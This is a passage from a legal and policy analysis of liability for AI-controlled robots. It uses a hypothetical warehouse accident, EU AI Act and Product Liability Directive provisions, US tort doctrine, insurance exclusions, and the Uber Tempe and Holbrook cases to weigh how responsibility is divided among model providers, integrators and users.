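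Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that disclosure duties do not adequately deal with responsibility split among many companies. Even a generous agreement to share information would mostly transfer what the provider already knows. If nobody has tested whether the model recognises a supporting carton, there is no result to disclose. The case for duties on providers therefore needs to include a duty to test as well as a duty to disclose.

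No integrator can rely on Article 25 yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems with listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. Even then, it will not apply directly to most robots.

### The change of July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the EU AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI in Section A products, which include toys and medical devices. Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products.

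| Part of the AI Act | What it does | Does it apply to high-risk AI in machinery? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | Decides when AI in a regulated product is high-risk | Yes |
| Article 60a | Lets member states allow testing in real-world conditions | Yes |
| Articles 102 to 112 | Amend other EU laws, deal with systems already on the market and schedule reviews | Yes |
| Articles 57 to 59 | Set up supervised test programmes called sandboxes | Only once machinery law contains the AI requirements |
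| Article 25 | Makes suppliers help the company responsible for the system | No |
| Article 26 | Makes deployers monitor the system and tell workers about it | No |
| Articles 53 and 55 | Set duties for general-purpose models | Not to the robot, but still to the model's provider |

The model provider keeps its duties because Article 2(2) limits only the rules for AI systems, not those for models. A robot could also be high-risk for a different reason, such as assigning work to the warehouse's staff based on their behaviour, in which case the rules on AI in employment could still apply in full.

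The July regulation requires the Commission to fill the gap in the Machinery Regulation by adding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its articles on quality management (Article 17), keeping logs (Article 19), monitoring after sale (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73). The list does not include Articles 25 and 26.

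If Article 25 is left out, the integrator might have to show that the training data met a legal standard while the provider held the data and had no matching duty to describe it. The Commission could try to write a similar provision into the new requirements, but its power is to add requirements for machines, and a duty on a company that supplies only a model would fit poorly among them.

The planning model in aisle four may not be subject to these requirements. The July regulation confirms that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health, and a bad choice of carton could do that. But to be high-risk, the AI must also belong to a product that needs an outside assessment. For AI, machinery law requires one only if learning software performs a safety function. An AI camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person could therefore be high-risk, while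 the model that decides which carton to pull probably would not be. If so, Article 25 wouldn't have helped this integrator even before July.

### Industry's reasons and the objections

Manufacturers reasonably complained that, under the earlier arrangement, a company building one robot would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, each with its own requirements and standards. The standards for the AI Act were also late. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing shortly before the law passed, described the change as replacing a dual framework with rules for the sector. Manufacturers can also use standards written for the AI Act until equivalents for machinery exist, so they don't have to start again. A small integrator would probably find one set of rules easier to follow, and inspectors who know machines would enforce it.

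The change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. The European Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A, but a paper from the Council of the EU (2026) recorded in April that the member states did not support this. In the end only machinery moved. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

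Critics can find support in the law's preamble. According to one recital, the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, and "complements" product laws "without duplicating them". A later recital justifies the move by saying that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. Both recitals can be true of different requirements, but the duty on suppliers in Article 25 had no obvious duplicate in machinery law.

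The result will also differ between products that use the same model. From August 2028, the maker of a high-risk surgical robot will be entitled to a written agreement with its model provider, because medical devices remain in Section A, but a warehouse integrator using the same model will not be. Legislators could have removed the double assessment and kept Article 25 for machinery, which would have addressed most of industry's complaint while preserving integrators' right to an agreement.

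### Calo's case for limited immunity

The law professor Ryan Calo made the opposite case in *Open Robotics* (2011), before robots ran on general models. He wanted robots to develop as personal computers had. A maker would sell an open platform, and other people would write software and add parts. Such a robot has no fixed function, so its maker cannot foresee everything buyers will do with it.

People usually lose data or money when computers fail, and courts compensate those losses less readily than the physical injuries a robot can cause. Calo feared that the makers of open robots would therefore face lawsuits over other people's software, and either leave the market or sell closed machines that do only a few things. Calo proposed giving these makers selective immunity for what users do with an open platform, comparable to the protection US law gives websites and firearms manufacturers.

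The argument applies well to many model providers. A university laboratory that publishes a robot model earns nothing from its use in a warehouse and has no staff to answer integrators' questions. If publication brought legal duties of uncertain extent, the laboratory might decide not to publish the model. Integrators would then have fewer models available and would depend more on the largest companies, whose terms are already hard to negotiate. Outside researchers would also lose the chance to find faults. NVIDIA has stronger reasons to keep sharing its models because it sells the computers that robots use. A uniform duty could therefore drive out the small providers first.

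But a general planning model decides what to do itself, while Calo's platform left those decisions to software that somebody else had written. In aisle four, the supervisor typed an ordinary request and the model chose the carton, so it is hard to call the accident something the user did with the platform. The US firearms law that Calo cited as a comparison also allows claims over defective guns. His argument for protecting providers is stronger when an integrator has retrained the model heavily or connected it to equipment the provider did not foresee.

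Calo was also writing about who pays for injuries. A legislature could limit a provider's liability and still require it to publish its test results. It could even make the limit on liability conditional on publication.

### Weights that anyone can download

Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case for this position. Once the provider has released the files, it can't track them or replace a faulty version. A user can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and publish the result under another name. A duty to monitor every robot or withdraw every copy would be impossible to fulfil, and would in practice forbid releasing the weights.

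The provider can still take on other duties. Before publishing the weights, it can test the model and describe its known failures. Afterwards, it can keep a contact address for fault reports, post warnings and release a corrected version. It could also invite integrators to register for safety notices, which would be little burden to anyone. The integrator would then have to decide whether to install the corrected version.

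EU law treats open-source models inconsistently. Article 53 frees providers from the documentation duty if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and basic information about it, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25 exempts free and open-source components from its requirement for a written agreement, but not general-purpose models. A provider could therefore owe an integrator no documentation under Article 53 but still need a written agreement with it under Article 25 if the integrator built a high-risk surgical robot. Providers cannot negotiate separately with everyone who downloads a model, so Article 25 could probably achieve no more than a standard licence with the test results attached.

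It is also uncertain which licences qualify as free and open-source. NVIDIA lets people use and alter GR00T without charge, but its licence ends if a user disables a guardrail without replacing it. A condition that protects bystanders might therefore disqualify the provider from an exemption, which would discourage providers from including such conditions.

### Aisle four with duties on the provider

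Suppose the law required the provider of the warehouse's planning model to test for common physical dangers, publish the results and act on reports. Before release, the provider would show the model 1,000 pictures of stacked goods and ask which item to move first. If the model chose an item that was holding up others in 40 of them, the provider would have to retrain it or tell integrators about the 4% failure rate. The integrator could then limit the height of stacks or keep people out of the aisle before the robot arrived.

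The same pictures would help with the dispute over fine-tuning, if the provider shared them as well as the score. The integrator could run them through its altered model. If the failures rose from 40 to 190, its own training would be the likely cause. If they stayed near 40, the fault was probably in the original model. The comparison would give both sides a measurement to use in place of plausible excuses, though it wouldn't settle every case, because the integrator's cameras and gripper also affect what the robot does.

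After release, a report of a near miss in another warehouse could protect the worker in aisle four. The integrator there would send the report to the provider, which would test for the fault, warn its other customers and offer a corrected model. The provider would also keep the old version running while those customers tested the new one. A provider that received only one report might reasonably wait for more, so the law would need to set how serious or frequent a problem must be before the provider must act.

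The duty would also have to apply when the provider's terms of service exclude safety-critical use. Otherwise most providers would add such an exclusion, which may be enough to end the duty to help under Article 25. It would be better to base the duty on the uses that the provider advertises or knows about. NVIDIA called its model ready for the factory floor, so it could hardly say that it had not foreseen material handling. A laboratory that released a model for research and discouraged commercial use would have a much lighter duty.

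As of December 2026, EU law gives the integrator only part of this. If the planning model counts as general-purpose and no open-source exemption applies, its provider must describe the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider doesn't have to run the test with the stacks, and it has to correct the fault only if the fault amounts to a systemic risk. The provider could be fined for withholding the required documentation, but the worker would still need her own legal claim to recover her $300,000.

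## The case for making every company liable to the injured person

The worker in aisle four knows that a robot pulled a carton from a stack, which then fell on her. She does not know whether the mistake began with the provider's training, the integrator's pictures of pallets or the warehouse's high stacks. If each company were liable only for its own part, she would have to find out before she could be sure of suing the right one. Expert examinations of the model, the fine-tuning and the robot's controls might cost $40,000 each, or $120,000 in total, for a claim worth $300,000. If she sued only the integrator and the court blamed the provider, she could lose even though everyone agreed that the robot's bad plan had broken her ankle.

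Under joint and several liability, the injured person could collect the whole $300,000 from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. They have the logs and contracts, and they employ engineers who can read them. If one company goes bankrupt, the others cover its share, so she can still collect the full amount.

Joint and several liability determines how much a liable company may have to pay, but a separate rule must establish which companies are liable. The EU recently rewrote its version of that rule to account for software.

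### Software makers as manufacturers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A company can be liable under it without having been careless. In a recital, the European Union calls liability without fault "the sole means of adequately addressing" how to share the risks of modern production fairly.

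Under Article 4, software is a product, and whoever develops a product or sells it under their own name is its manufacturer. As in machinery law, "manufacturer" therefore covers more than the robot's manufacturer. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points to recital 13, which treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on the German version of the law, explains that software counts as a product however the supplier delivers it, so a model supplied online is still a product. Even if a court decided that the planning model was a service, it would count as a component under Article 4 if the robot needed it to perform one of its functions.

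No court has ruled on whether downloadable weights are only information, which the recitals exclude. A provider might argue that they are, because they are a list of numbers, but that argument looks weak when the numbers control a machine.

In practice, "every company" means every company whose own product was defective. Article 8 makes the integrator liable for the finished robot, including any defective component it built in. The provider is liable too if its model was defective and made the robot defective. If the provider is based outside the EU, the worker can also claim against the importer or the provider's authorised representative. The company that built the arm would probably owe her nothing, because nothing was wrong with the arm, and neither would the warehouse, which only used the robot.

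The Directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property, but not the warehouse's lost business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it also excludes purely financial losses, and gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

### Proving a defect without the records

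The worker still has to prove that the robot was defective, that she was hurt and that the defect caused the injury. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the supplier presented the product, so a provider's ban on safety-critical uses is relevant. But the court also considers reasonably foreseeable use and the other products likely to be connected to it, so the ban alone doesn't determine whether the product is defective.

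Under Article 9, once the injured person has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the order is proportionate and protects trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, so a file of ten million motor readings would probably not be enough. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a company may have to compile or classify its material, which is a large change in countries where claimants could previously demand few documents.

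Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The parties could dispute whether there was an obvious malfunction in aisle four. The provider would say that the arm moved smoothly and within its limits, while the worker would say that a warehouse robot has plainly malfunctioned if it brings down a stack when asked to clear some cartons.

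She may do better with Article 10(4), which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She would then need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. A test in which the model picked a supporting carton in 40 of 1,000 pictures would help, particularly if the pictures resembled aisle four. The defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 9 requires only defendants to disclose evidence, and only evidence they have. If the injured person sues the integrator alone, it doesn't entitle her to the provider's logs, and if the provider has already deleted them in the ordinary course of business, there may be nothing to disclose. She therefore has good reason to sue both companies quickly.

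### Updates and retraining

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. "Control" includes the ability to supply updates. A provider that replaces its online model therefore can't defend itself by showing that the previous model was safe, and neither can an integrator that agreed to receive the updates.

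The Directive doesn't order anyone to fix a model, but a provider that knows about a fault and doesn't fix it can expect to pay for the injuries. The rule is less clear for downloadable weights. Read literally, "the ability to supply" updates covers a provider that can publish a new version but can't install it on anyone's robot. A court might think it unfair to hold that provider liable when an integrator ignored the new version for a year.

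The Directive also leaves a gap when customers retrain a model themselves. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. But Article 4 takes the meaning of "substantial" from product safety law where that law sets a threshold, and retraining a model may not meet the Machinery Regulation's threshold. If the warehouse retrained the model without the integrator's permission, it might not count as a manufacturer, the integrator could argue that the defect arose after delivery, and the worker might have no product claim against either. If the integrator had consented to the retraining, it would remain liable.

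The result is different if the warehouse connects a new model from another provider without the integrator's consent. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, the maker of a defective component added this way is liable if the component is itself a product, as software is.

Article 11 also excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would be hard to apply to a fault that shows up in a few hundred photographs. Countries may withhold it, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will do so while Germany will mostly keep it.

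### What the companies can settle among themselves

When several companies are liable, Article 12 allows courts to hold them jointly and severally liable, and Article 15 prevents any of them from using a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. Under Article 13, they owe no less if a third party, such as the warehouse, also contributed to the accident. Her own fault can reduce what they owe, though she was doing her job by scanning labels beside a stack.

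Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, and Article 15 protects only the injured person, so supplier disclaimers can determine which company bears the loss. If the integrator pays the $300,000 and a court would have attributed 40% of the loss to the model, the integrator could expect to recover $120,000 from the provider. The cap in their contract would reduce that to $40,000, and the integrator would recover nothing if it had promised to indemnify the provider. Local law may limit the effect of such terms. German courts, for example, can strike out unfair standard terms even between businesses.

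The Directive allows one exception to recourse. An integrator can agree in advance not to seek recourse from a software supplier that has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, counting its parent and partner companies. A start-up of 12 people could then sell a gripping model without facing recourse claims from integrators that had agreed to this, though the injured person could still sue it directly. An integrator with 20 staff gets no similar protection against a large model provider, although small integrators dealing with large providers are the more common imbalance in this industry.

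Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university laboratory that publishes a robot model would usually qualify. A company that gives away model weights to help sell its chips might not, because supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. If an integrator builds an exempt model into a robot, only the integrator is liable for the model's defects, so the injured worker's compensation depends on the integrator's ability to pay.

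### Where the Directive is already national law

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into their own law. Among the largest members, only Germany is known to have done so. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced that the Bundestag, the German parliament, would vote on 8 October, and Nicolas reports that it passed the law that month. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Italy, Poland and the Netherlands had drafts, France had taken only first steps, and Spain had made no known public progress.

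A directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another. If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured worker would have to rely on its older law, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as they can. The older rules also still govern robots put on the market before the cut-off date, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring a product under the new rules. If a robot's model changes every few months, lawyers will probably argue about which update did so.

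The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove, including those against companies that use AI. According to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026), the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October. So a delivery driver who blames the warehouse for its tall stacks must still use national negligence law.

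### Workers' compensation in the United States

An injured American worker would start with workers' compensation, the insurance that employers in nearly every state must carry. It pays for medical treatment and part of the lost wages, commonly two-thirds, whoever was at fault, but it doesn't pay for pain and suffering. In return for this coverage, the worker usually can't sue the employer, except for deliberate harm and in a few other cases.

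Anyone who wants full compensation therefore has to sue someone else. In the aisle four case, that means the integrator, the robot manufacturer or the model provider. The warehouse may have caused much of the danger by piling cartons beside a walkway, but its suppliers face the lawsuit. In most states they can't make the employer contribute unless it agreed to indemnify them. An integrator could put such an indemnity in the lease, and a warehouse manager might sign it without realising that it gives away much of the employer's protection.

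### When the maker of a component is liable

Many state courts follow the component parts doctrine, which gives American suppliers a defence. The doctrine is usually stated as in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. If the component was sound, the maker is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

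This rule protects the arm's maker because the arm worked as designed. The model provider's position is harder to predict. It could argue that its general model was sound and that the integrator chose to use it around tall stacks. The worker could reply that a model sold for planning physical work is itself defective if it often plans to remove objects that support others. A court would have to decide what a general model is supposed to be good at, which is seldom in question for a component such as a valve or a sheet of steel.

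If the court found the model sound, the provider's liability would depend on whether it had substantially participated in the integrator's work. Selling access on standard terms probably wouldn't count, but sending engineers to fine-tune the model, choose the cameras and test it in the aisle might. The doctrine could therefore discourage a provider from giving help that would make the robot safer. The EU rule is better in this respect because a component maker's liability depends on whether its component was defective, not on how much it helped. However, the Directive excuses a component maker if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions, and the provider in the aisle four case would certainly argue that it did.

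A federal judge in Florida applied these ideas to an AI model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. The judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The judge also let her pursue Google as a component maker, finding it plausible that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the model was defective or Google was liable.

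The ruling suggests that a model provider can't count on early dismissal just because another company built the product. But the mother alleged that Google had unusually close ties to the app's founders, who were former employees. An integrator that signs up online for a planning model has no such history with its provider. A robot case would be simpler in one respect, because moving a carton isn't speech.

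### The warehouse claim in three places

States also differ on joint and several liability. Massachusetts keeps it, while Florida has largely abolished it, so each defendant there generally pays only the share of damages that matches its share of the fault. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury in 2025 put 33% of the blame for a fatal crash on Tesla, whose Autopilot system was switched on, and 67% on the driver. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

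Suppose the court in the aisle four case holds both the integrator and the model provider liable, and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the integrator, 20% to the provider and 30% to the warehouse.

In Germany, the worker's statutory accident insurance pays for treatment and some lost income, and largely bars her from suing her employer, much as American workers' compensation does. She sues the integrator and the provider under the new law, asks for the logs and test results, and relies on the presumption for complex cases. Under Article 13, she appears to be able to recover the full $300,000 from either company. But in other injury cases German courts have deducted the share of an employer protected by accident insurance, and they may have to decide whether they can do so here. If the integrator pays in full, it can seek the provider's share under German law, unless the two companies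 agreed otherwise in their contract. With 20 parts assigned to the provider and 50 to the integrator, that share is about $86,000.

In Florida, she has no similar presumption, but American courts give her wide access to documents, including those of companies she hasn't sued. The provider asks the judge to dismiss the claim against it under the component parts doctrine, but the judge refuses. The jury can assign fault to the warehouse even though she can't sue it. She collects $150,000 from the integrator and $60,000 from the provider, but can't recover the warehouse's $90,000 share.

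In Massachusetts, she can collect all $300,000 from either supplier. The one that pays can recover half from the other, because the state divides contribution equally among the liable companies, regardless of how much each was at fault. The provider could therefore end up paying $150,000 even though it was a fifth responsible.

| What she can collect from the suppliers | Germany | Florida | Massachusetts |
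|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | $300,000, or $210,000 if the court deducts the warehouse's share | $210,000 | $300,000 |
| The integrator has no money or insurance | The same, all from the provider | $60,000 | $300,000, all from the provider |
| The integrator has no money or insurance, and the model was not defective | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In all three places, the insurer that paid for her treatment and wages can usually claim some of this money back. The last row matters most to a worker whose employer leased from a small integrator. Joint and several liability helps a worker only if the law makes a second company liable and that company can pay.

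### What insurers cover

The integrator's insurer paid $200,000 in the earlier example, but under some American policies an insurer might now pay nothing. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds form CG 40 47 to a general liability policy removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI. Form CG 35 08 does the same for policies that cover a company's products and finished work.

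The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A planning model that writes its plans as text seems to fit this definition. An integrator could argue that a vision-language-action model does not, because it creates only movements, but the integrator might have to sue its own insurer to settle whether a movement counts as a "response".

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Berkley's wording excluded "any actual or alleged use" of AI, but only from policies on directors' decisions and professional mistakes, which don't normally pay for injuries such as a broken ankle. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, mainly against financial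 losses when a model does worse than its seller promised.

Workers' compensation is more dependable, because the employer's policy must pay the benefits set by state law whether a forklift or an AI model caused the injury. The companies an injured worker can sue may not have enough insurance, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't require them to have any. Article 20 does require the Commission to report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance. A warehouse that leases a robot would be wise to ask for the integrator's policy and read the exclusions.

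### Deep pockets and abandoned markets

The usual complaint about joint and several liability is that the richest company pays the full damages, however small its part in the accident. If a provider is 5% responsible for a $300,000 injury and the integrator is bankrupt, the provider pays the whole $300,000 instead of its $15,000 share. Lawyers know this and will look for a reason to include the provider in every claim.

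Supporters reply that wealth alone doesn't make a company liable, since the worker still has to prove a defect in the model. They add that somebody must bear the bankrupt company's share. The provider could have refused to supply an uninsured integrator or charged it more, while the worker had no say in who built the robot. This argument is persuasive for an online service with named customers, but much less so for downloadable weights, whose provider may never learn that the integrator existed.

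Some states have sought a compromise. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the responsibility. The provider with 5% of the responsibility would then not owe the whole loss, but the worker would again bear the risk that another liable company is bankrupt.

Liability can also drive component suppliers out of useful markets. DuPont sold small amounts of Teflon to Vitek, a company that made jaw implants. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and hundreds of patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases, partly because courts accepted that its material was sound, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

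Model providers could react the same way to robots that lift patients out of bed, where an injury is foreseeable and the fees are small. Patients would then lose a useful machine, and nurses would keep hurting their backs. But DuPont sold a general material and had no part in designing the implant, whereas a planning model determines how the robot moves. Congress also solved the problem with an exemption for one market, so the precedent doesn't support excusing model providers in every market.

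If legislators wanted to exempt providers of care robots, they could still pay the injured from a fund. The US does this for vaccines, with a tax on each dose, and Article 8 of the Directive lets EU countries use compensation schemes when no liable company can pay. At the injury rate assumed earlier, a yearly levy of $300 per robot would cover the claims but not administrative costs. Injured patients would be paid without having to prove which company's product was defective. But unless the fund employed its own investigators, nobody might find out why the robot had made that movement.

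## Risks that end up with no owner

A compensation fund could pay every injured patient without making anyone responsible for preventing the next injury. The four positions differ on how often a risk would be left without an owner. Supporters of dividing duties by contract expect the companies to find an owner for every risk if they list the tasks carefully. The other three positions rest partly on doubt that any such list would be complete.

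### What counts as a gap

A risk has no owner if a precaution would have worked but no single party had the duty, the power and the knowledge to take it. A provider that could retrain its model but has no duty to make it safer doesn't own the risk. Nor does an integrator that has a duty to assess a hazard but no way to discover it.

A risk with no owner is different from a duty that its owner ignores. Suppose the provider had told the integrator that 4% of the time its model picks a carton that is supporting others, and the integrator had leased out the robot without limiting the height of the stacks. The integrator would have owned the risk and done nothing about it. Inspections and fines can deal with that neglect. They can't deal with a risk that has no owner, because there is nobody to fine until somebody assigns the duty or provides the power or information needed to carry it out.

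The definition needs two qualifications. Knowledge has to include what a party could have found out with reasonable effort, or a company could escape responsibility by not looking. The party must also have been able to recognise the duty as its own before the accident, since a court can often decide afterwards that somebody should have taken more care. With these qualifications, it is debatable whether aisle four was a gap. The integrator had to assess the hazards and could have tested the model on pictures of stacks, so the answer depends on whether a firm with 20 employees could reasonably have been expected to think of that test.

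Writers on responsibility have mostly focused on blame after the event. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict or control them well enough to deserve the blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) disputes that autonomous AI creates such a gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

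*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can find gaps in responsibility before anyone gets hurt. Analysts draw a diagram of the parties and their tasks, then check whether each task could be missing, duplicated, late, assigned to the wrong party or assigned to a party that already has too much to do. An overloaded party may be unable to carry out a task even though it is formally responsible for it.

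### Tempe: three ways to brake

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car, and Uber had added the automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, reported in 2019 that Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing how it classified her. Ryan and colleagues explain that each change erased the record of her movement, so the system couldn't predict her path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the warning to Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds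 before the impact.

Volvo's emergency braking could have acted sooner, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control. It did so because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber and Volvo resolved the conflicts after the crash and left the braking on, so the precaution had been possible.

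Each safeguard depended on another. Volvo's braking was off because Uber's system was in control, and Uber's system delayed hard braking because a person was supposed to be watching. That person, Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before, and it did little to check that the remaining person paid attention.

Vasquez ignored a duty she knew she had, whereas the missing backup was closer to a gap in responsibility. Uber could have provided a backup and knew that Volvo's was off. But Ryan and colleagues could not identify any legal duty that Uber had broken by deactivating the braking or by analysing the risks so poorly, only departures from good engineering practice. Even the safety assessment that the federal government asked for was voluntary.

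The consequences fell mainly on the operator, Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. This resembles Elish's crumple zone, although Vasquez's inattention was serious and the NTSB named it as the probable cause. Ryan and colleagues regret the settlement because a trial could have tested what a company owes in such a case.

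Uber designed the driving system, fitted it to the car and ran the tests, so in practice it was already the single answerable company. But it did not have to convince anyone else that the car was safe. Making one company answerable would have closed that gap if it had come with an approval scheme like the one Britain is introducing, because an assessor would presumably have asked what would stop the car if the operator looked away. A contract between Volvo and Uber could have made one company accountable for emergency braking, but that company would almost certainly have been Uber, which had chosen to turn the braking off.

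The NTSB found that Uber hadn't designed the system to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings, an earlier fault that a legal duty to test the model might have exposed. Uber faced liability for injuries throughout, but the prospect of paying for a death didn't lead it to keep a second braking system.

### Wanda Holbrook and the wall between zones

Wanda Holbrook maintained robots at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of her employer, had bought robots from FANUC and hired Prodomax, a Canadian integrator, to turn them into assembly lines. According to *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021), retractable walls divided her line into six zones. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The robots in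 that zone stopped and its walls rose, while the rest of the line kept running.

On 7 July 2015 a robot from zone 150 got stuck while reaching over the lowered wall into zone 140. Holbrook had shut down zone 150, but then climbed over the wall instead of walking round to the other door, so zone 140 still had power and the wall on its far side stayed down. After she moved the stuck robot, the sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty fixture, which could happen if a part shifted by four millimetres. A robot from zone 130 reached in with a new part and crushed her head.

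Each zone's safeguards protected anyone who entered through its door, but not someone who crossed into it from another zone. Within hours of her death, a change to the program made the whole line shut down whenever anyone opened any door. That precaution needed no new equipment, though it would have stopped far more production each time a robot jammed.

The litigation shows how long it can take to find out who owned such a risk. Regulators fined her employer $7,000 over its lockout procedure, which is meant to keep machines off during maintenance. According to a 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, the employer stopped paying workers' compensation in April 2016, arguing that she had been acting outside the scope of her job, and later settled for $125,000. Food Manufacturing reported that her husband sued the suppliers FANUC, Prodomax, Flex-N-Gate,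 Nachi and Lincoln Electric.

The other defendants then left the case. In August 2019 the judge dismissed a robot maker because none of its machines had been involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. FANUC left by agreement in June 2021. That September the judge dismissed the claims against Flex-N-Gate, which had bought the line but neither made nor sold it. By then, six years after Holbrook's death, only the integrator still faced her husband's claims.

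Prodomax argued that Holbrook had misused the line in a way it couldn't have foreseen. The judge rejected this defence because Prodomax's own engineering manager had said the walls were there to stop people from crossing between zones. The wall she climbed was only 37 inches higher than a raised platform in front of it. Prodomax therefore knew about the risk and, as the line's designer, had the power to reduce it. In the autumn of 2021 it was still undecided whether Prodomax had also failed in its duty, since the judge left open the possibility that the line was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. By the definition above, Holbrook's death looks more like a disputed breach of duty than a gap.

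The judge also held that the line's control program was a product, or part of one. This helped the defendants, because it meant that her husband could bring only a product claim, not an ordinary negligence claim, and that Michigan's cap on damages in product cases would apply. *Software Liability* (2022), a comment on the case by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that courts have largely declined to treat software as a product and that this ruling may be an outlier.

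Dividing responsibility by contract depends on the parties agreeing on one contract. Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax had exchanged standard forms with different terms, so their contract did little to settle matters between them. Flex-N-Gate's terms included an indemnity, under which it wanted Prodomax to pay its legal bills. Prodomax's terms, sent with its quotation, contained no such promise. In October 2021, more than eight years after the companies agreed a price of about $3.5 million, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan ruled that a jury would have to decide whether the quotation had been an offer, because the answer determined whether the indemnity applied.

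Making one company answerable for the finished installation fits this case best. Only Prodomax had designed the zones as a whole, and standards already called for integrators to assess the complete application. A clear legal rule assigning that responsibility might have spared Holbrook's husband years of argument about the other suppliers. It might not have saved her, because a company responsible for a risk can still misjudge it. Joint and several liability would have added little once the other suppliers had left the case, and a duty on model providers to test their models would not have applied because no AI model was involved.

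### People who never agreed to anything

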